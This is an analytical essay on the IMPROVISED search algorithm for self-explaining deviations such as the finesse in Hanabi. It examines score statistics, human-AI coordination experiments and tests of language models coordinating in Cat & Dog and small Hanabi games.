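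Another possible reason, which the paper doesn't test, is that human experts have a convention for which card Bob should play, while IMPROVISED has to infer the card from the public belief. Under that belief, his newest card may be the most likely to be playable, since teammates would probably have given a hint about an older one if it were playable. But when two cards are about equally likely to be playable, there is a good chance that Bob plays the wrong one and the team loses a life, so Alice may do better to stay with the blueprint.

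The count in full games fits this rate. The clone reached 1,183 finesse-complete situations in 1,000 games, or about 118 per hundred games, and 29 finesses would be about a quarter of those. The comparison is rough because a team that deviates will reach different positions. Hu and colleagues say expert players finesse much more often.

The July 2022 preprint reported a smaller test with 200 situations, in which variant P made 62 finesses, variant E 51 and SPARTA 15. Hu and colleagues noted there that P's lead was in line with their hypothesis that people judge a strange move by its chance of improving the outcome. In the larger test P led by only 269 to 264, which the final version describes as roughly equal. The earlier lead was already weak evidence, since a difference of 11 is little more than one standard error if the two counts are treated as independent samples. In the full games E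 led 29 to 21, which could also be chance. Even a real lead for P would not have shown much about human reasoning, because neither version of the paper compares the algorithms' choices with people's decisions in the same positions.

The preprint's abstract called IMPROVISED the first method to produce finesses, which is hard to reconcile with the 15 finesses SPARTA made in the same paper. The final abstract says only that IMPROVISED can produce them.

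### Where the extra points came from

In full games, variant E raised the average score from 17.80 to 23.54, the largest gain in the results. Finesses directly account for little of this 5.7-point gain. Each finesse puts two cards on the piles, so the 29 finesses in 100 games contributed at most 58 points, or about 0.6 points per game.

A more generous estimate comes from the selected situations, where variant E made 264 finesses and gained an average of 0.90 points per game. If the finesses produced the whole gain, including any later benefits, each was worth about 3.4 points. At that rate, 29 finesses would add one point per game in the full games, which leaves more than four points unexplained.

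Hu and colleagues do not define the ± figures, but they are probably standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an average. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports Hanabi scores with standard errors. Multiplying a standard error by the square root of the number of games gives the standard deviation, which measures the spread of scores between games. For the blueprint, this calculation gives between 8 and 9 points for both the run of about 1,000 games and the run of 100, as expected if the ± figures are standard errors.

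On this reading, the spread in full games fell from $0.85\times\sqrt{100}=8.5$ points to $0.14\times\sqrt{100}=1.4$. A spread of 8.5 around an average of 17.8 is very wide for a game with a maximum of 25. The clone probably lost all three lives in some games and scored zero. For instance, losing 18 games in 100 and averaging 21.7 in the rest would give roughly the same average and spread.

If the ± figures are standard errors, the team lost none of its 100 games with IMPROVISED. A single zero among 100 games with an average of 23.54 would by itself raise the standard error to about 0.24, well above the reported 0.14. In the example with 18 lost games, avoiding those losses would account for 3.9 of the 5.7 points gained. These are inferences from the averages, since the paper doesn't report how many games were lost.

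One-sided search can produce the same pattern. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* applied SPARTA to a human-imitating policy in two-player Hanabi, with only one player searching. The average score rose from 19.72 ± 0.10 to 23.49 ± 0.02 over 4,000 games, where the ± figures are explicitly standard errors. The standard deviation across games therefore fell from about 6.3 points to about 1.3. A three-player finesse cannot have contributed, because these games had only two players.

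Policies that imitate people also copy their blunders. Hu, Wu and colleagues explain in that paper that a few simulated moves are often enough to expose the worst ones, which may be why search helps these policies so much. A form of search that keeps the player close to human moves was particularly good at preventing the loss of all three lives. Much of the gain from IMPROVISED could also come from avoiding blunders.

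This is not certain, because the two experiments had different numbers of players and searched over different moves. The two-player search could change any move its player made. IMPROVISED, as Hu and colleagues describe it, could change only hints to Cathy and plays by Bob, and it is not obvious how such a narrow search would prevent every loss. Some of its joint deviations may not have required Bob to change his move. Suppose Alice gives Cathy an unusual hint that stops her from playing a bad card, and Bob plays a card he already knows to be safe. The algorithm counts this as a joint deviation if the blueprint would never give that hint. But if Bob would have played the card anyway, a search by Alice alone could have found the hint. Hu and colleagues say that IMPROVISED discovers many kinds of deviation besides finesses, but they don't count them or report how many points each kind brings.

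The final score is also not exceptional for three players. *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) lists 24.83 for a rule-based program combined with SPARTA. Hu and colleagues present the higher score as a secondary result. To show how much of the improvement comes from planning for two players to deviate, they would need to compare the score with that of a one-sided search from the same blueprint. They ran SPARTA on full games, where it made its three finesses, but they do not report its score.

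## Would it work with people and unfamiliar AI partners?

### What the preprint claimed

In the July 2022 preprint, Hu and colleagues presented self-explaining deviations as a step towards AI that works well with people. They argued that an artificial teammate should understand what a person means when they depart from convention, and should do the same itself when that would help. In the final version, they are more cautious about unfamiliar teammates.

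No person played in any of the tests. The behaviour clone only imitated people, and Alice and Bob both ran IMPROVISED, so the finesses show that the algorithm can coordinate with itself. Nobody tested whether the algorithm and a person would decode each other's hints.

Such a test would have been impractical at the time because the search was too slow. In the preprint, Hu and colleagues suggested training a network to estimate $q(s,a,r)$, the value of a pair of moves, so that the players would no longer need millions of simulated games. They warned that these estimates would be hard to get right in situations that follow a deviation, because the blueprint never reaches those situations on its own and its games therefore contain no examples to learn from.

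### Imitated players and real ones

An agent trained to play with an imitation of people can do much worse with real people. In their work on human-regularised search, Hu, Wu and colleagues trained a policy to imitate human players, using about 240,000 two-player Hanabi games from the website BoardGameArena. They then used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play as well as possible with that policy. The agent averaged 23.19 points with the imitation policy but only 16.73 with 56 real people.

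The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. The clone always makes the move with the highest predicted probability, which avoids many human mistakes, and 19 of the 56 people were beginners or newcomers. But Hu, Wu and colleagues also suspected that the agent had adapted to the clone's quirks and learned habits that didn't carry over to people.

To work with people, IMPROVISED also needs to predict their moves well. If a person plays Alice, the blueprint has to predict which moves that person would almost never make. The two-player clone's top prediction matched the human move 63.63% of the time.

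Three-player games are harder to predict. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built artificial test partners from 46,525 three-player games by experienced online players. They trained models to imitate the players, then improved them with reinforcement learning that penalised drifting away from human play. The partners' first choice matched the human move in 43% to 44% of cases. In about one case in eight, the human move was not among their six most likely moves, which would be about seven moves in a typical game of 58 turns.

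Many positions have several sensible moves, so not every unexpected move would look like a mistake. But IMPROVISED assumes that surprising moves are deliberate, so Bob could mistake a person's unusual style for a signal and play a card blind.

The coordination challenge would be a natural next test for IMPROVISED because it includes three-player games, which allow finesses. In the challenge's first results, the artificial partners averaged 20.86 points with each other. The best newcomer in three-player games was DeepSeek-R1, a language model, which averaged 14.62 over 100 games when its prompt described the players' conventions. These figures are total scores and don't show how either side handled surprising moves. The initial leaderboard doesn't include IMPROVISED.

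Entering IMPROVISED in the challenge would be difficult because it needs to know its teammates' policies exactly, and the organisers keep those policies secret to stop entrants from tailoring agents to them. An entrant would have to estimate a blueprint from the 1,221 three-player games that the organisers released. The full evaluation also takes 1,000 games, which would occupy one machine for more than a year at the original speed. Even a good result would leave open whether IMPROVISED works with people, since the challenge uses artificial partners. Dizdarević and colleagues say that the ultimate check on those partners is direct play with people.

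### How people respond to strange moves

Hu, Wu and colleagues did test their agents with people. They recruited volunteers through gaming forums, social media and advertisements. Each volunteer played one two-player game with a human expert who had more than 500 hours of experience, one with the agent trained with the clone, and one with a newer agent designed to stay closer to human play. The platform disabled chat and assigned random names. To help hide their identity, the AI agents paused before moving.

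| Volunteers | With a human expert | With the clone-trained agent | With the human-regularised agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |
| 17 beginners | 9.12 ± 2.65 | 14.82 ± 2.42 | 14.47 ± 2.63 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.57 ± 2.27 | 19.48 ± 1.64 | 18.52 ± 1.79 |
| 14 experts | 23.14 ± 0.60 | 16.93 ± 2.41 | 19.29 ± 2.14 |

The total includes two newcomers. The ± figures are standard errors, and most groups are too small for fine comparisons. But experts clearly did much better with other experts than with beginners. Hu, Wu and colleagues attribute the experts' success with each other to well-known conventions their community shares. Those conventions probably also contributed to the low scores with beginners, who may not have known what an expert's hint meant.

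This is a warning for anyone who wants an AI to start a finesse with a stranger. The game had only two players, so the three-player finesse could not arise. The risk is similar, though, because IMPROVISED assumes that any partner in Bob's role will understand Alice's hint.

The newer agent takes almost the opposite approach to surprising moves. It builds on a form of search that chooses moves with probability

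$$P(a)\ \propto\ \pi(a)\,\exp\!\big[Q(a)/\lambda\big]$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability of the move under a starting policy, $Q(a)$ is the score that the search expects from it, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search sticks to the starting policy. In the games with people, $\lambda$ was 2. Suppose the starting policy rates a normal hint as 500 times likelier than a strange one. The strange hint would then need an expected advantage of $2\times\ln 500\approx12.4$ points to become equally likely. A finesse puts two cards on the piles, so this search would hardly ever start one from such a policy.

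Hu, Wu and Foerster worked on both papers. The one on human-regularised search explains the caution: strange moves can confuse people, who may abandon their normal play or even quit because they think their partner makes no sense. In a second experiment, experts played repeated games with both agents, averaging 22.23 points with the newer one and 21.21 with the other. The difference favours staying close to human play, but it could be due to chance (p = 0.097).

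Earlier work had found that people don't necessarily trust an AI partner they score well with. For *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues asked 29 people to play three two-player games with each of two AI partners, without telling them which was which. One was SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules, and the other had learned through other-play, the method designed for agents that haven't played together before.

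Participants' scores with the two partners did not differ significantly, but participants preferred SmartBot and said they trusted and understood it more. Experienced players rated the learned agent especially harshly. One participant scored 70 points over three games with the learned agent and 35 with SmartBot, yet gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. Another, whose hints the learned agent had ignored, complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

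Siu and colleagues did not measure finesses, and their learned agent's odd moves were not self-explaining deviations. People might welcome a finesse more than those moves, because a partner can in principle work out the reason for it. But a person who misses the reason sees only a disastrous hint, and experienced players may quickly lose patience with a teammate who gives one.

### Language models and the trampoline

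Language models offer another way for unfamiliar partners to coordinate, because they can read a game's rules and reason about it without practice. In November 2026, Hayler and colleagues, including Lupu and Foerster from the original paper, tested this on the trampoline-tiger game and several others. They asked models from different developers to write programs that play both roles, then paired one program's Alice with another program's Bob.

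The trampoline and the tiger were equally likely in this version, but the models were not told this. Each pairing played 100 episodes. Various models found the best plan, which MAPPO and QMIX had mostly missed. The language models did not need a shared blueprint or an agreed response function, because they could consider both players' moves together from the description.

The game had been public since 2022, so some models may have seen the solution in training. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same kind of program often failed at the Cat & Dog game, which is older and has a recommended solution that is just as public.

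### Two codes for one light

In Cat & Dog, the game from *Off-Belief Learning*, Alice can use a light to signal an animal to Bob. The safe plan is to remove the barrier and collect 5 points. Hayler and colleagues also let Bob take 0.5 points instead of guessing. They told each model that its program would play with independently written ones, but most programs still used the light as a code.

| Model | One program in both roles | Two programs from the same model | Programs from different models |
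|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Average | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |

The middle column rests on only three pairs of programs per model, so its individual figures are rough, but the overall drop is large. A program nearly always decoded its own signals correctly, but programs from different models would have done better by leaving the game at once for 1 point.

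Many programs put the words in order and matched "cat" with "on" and "dog" with "off". Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, which made "off" mean cat. Both rules seem natural once chosen. In a related test, the models chose each move directly instead of writing programs. Gemini 3 Pro took "on" to mean cat, while GPT-5.2 took it to mean dog on the grounds that a light is a kind of warning.

This disagreement can't arise in the trampoline-tiger game, because the payoffs determine what the jump means. It makes sense only if there is a trampoline. Turning on the light, by contrast, has the same effect on the payoff whether Alice sees a cat or a dog, and swapping the two animals would leave the game unchanged. Bob can tell that Alice meant something by the light, but he can't work out which animal she saw by reasoning about her motives.

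The same difference appears if we apply IMPROVISED to Cat & Dog. Let the blueprint be the safe plan, worth 5 points, so that turning on the light is a deviation. If Bob replies "cat", the pair gain 10 points when the animal is a cat. When it is a dog, Alice would keep to the safe plan instead. The reply therefore scores

$$0.5\times\max(10,5)+0.5\times\max(-10,5)=7.5$$

The reply "dog" also scores 7.5, so the softmax gives the two replies equal probabilities. Alice therefore expects about 0 points from using the light and removes the barrier. IMPROVISED would avoid the mistake that most of the programs made, if both players started from the safe blueprint.

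Language models do better at reading intentions when the situation favours one interpretation. Hayler and colleagues also tested a game in which one player shows a card from her own hand to indicate a card in her partner's. In some rounds the best hint shares no feature with the target, and the partner has to find the target by elimination. When four models chose moves directly, they gave the hint that people would give in every round of three types and in 94% of rounds of the hardest type. Programs that models wrote for the same game did poorly because they defaulted to arbitrary codes such as alphabetical order.

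### More reasoning and better instructions

More reasoning did not reliably help with Cat & Dog. GPT-5 mini averaged 3.23 points at low reasoning effort and 0.86 at high effort. Hayler and colleagues found that longer reasoning made the smaller models more likely to imagine a shared convention and assume their partner would follow it.

Some larger models, playing as Alice, removed the barrier more often at high effort than at low effort. Claude Opus 5 went from 0% to 74%, and Grok 4.5 from 26% to 49%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 11%, while its predecessor GPT-5.2 had removed the barrier in about 75% of cases. Telling GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy reduced its rate to about 5%, although the copies had no consistent code to rely on.

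The models did better with a short shared instruction to avoid any signal whose meaning they could swap for an equally good one. With this instruction, programs from different models averaged 4.46 points, close to the safe score of 5. The instruction should still allow the trampoline plan, because the meaning of a jump is not arbitrary.

Hayler and colleagues also used an automated search to find a better instruction. The resulting instruction includes the advice to "avoid actions that are good only if a partner infers one specific unstated rationale". This is sensible for Cat & Dog, but taken literally it would rule out both the jump and the finesse.

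Even the hand-written instruction lowered Grok 4.1 Fast's score in a ten-round version of Cat & Dog, where partners can safely establish a code in the early rounds and use it later. Playing with itself, Grok averaged 95.80 points without the instruction. With the instruction, it took the safe option every time and scored 50, so a rule that protects strangers from arbitrary codes can also stop them from developing a useful one.

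### Language models in Hanabi

Hayler and colleagues found similar failures in a small two-player version of Hanabi with three colours, three ranks and a single life. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro tried to get GPT-5.2 to play a newly drawn red 1 by pointing out all the 1s in GPT-5.2's hand. The hint also covered an older yellow 1, which was useless because the team had already played a yellow 1. GPT-5.2 played the older card on the assumption that a good partner would never hint at a useless one, and the team lost its only life and scored zero.

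Like Bob in a finesse, GPT-5.2 correctly assumed that its partner had a good reason for the hint, but the two models used different criteria for a good hint. IMPROVISED avoids this problem only by giving both players the same blueprint and response function.

Hayler and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark in which the strongest language models averaged around 15 points in full Hanabi, even with software that made some deductions for them. Those scores are inflated because the benchmark let teams keep their points after losing all their lives. Experienced human players average more than 20.

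*Don't Make the LLM Read the Graph* (Sun, Meng and colleagues, April 2026) tests the finesse directly. The model takes the place of the player who receives the hint, like Cathy, and the right answer is to wait because another player has to play a card first. The test leaves out Bob's harder task, the blind play, which is the part IMPROVISED was designed for.

Gemini 2.5 Flash chose to wait only about 20% of the time, but it always waited when a planning program gave it a shortlist of three moves with waiting ranked first. A weaker model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, improved from 10% to 80% when its prompt included a summary of what each player knew.

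These results are weak evidence about what language models can do now. The models were already old when the study appeared, and the main comparisons used about 20 trials per condition. The summary also contained the words "Do not play card 3", so a model could answer correctly by following that instruction. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They found that a random shortlist without the planner's reasoning did not help, but this does not show that the models understood the finesse.

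Llama 3.1 70B gave the most telling wrong answers. It was right in all 20 trials without a shortlist, and again when it had to choose from one. When it could overrule the shortlist, it rejected the advice to wait in 90% of trials. In one example, its explanation was that a hint about a green card was a direct signal to play it, which is the usual reading of such a hint but was wrong here.
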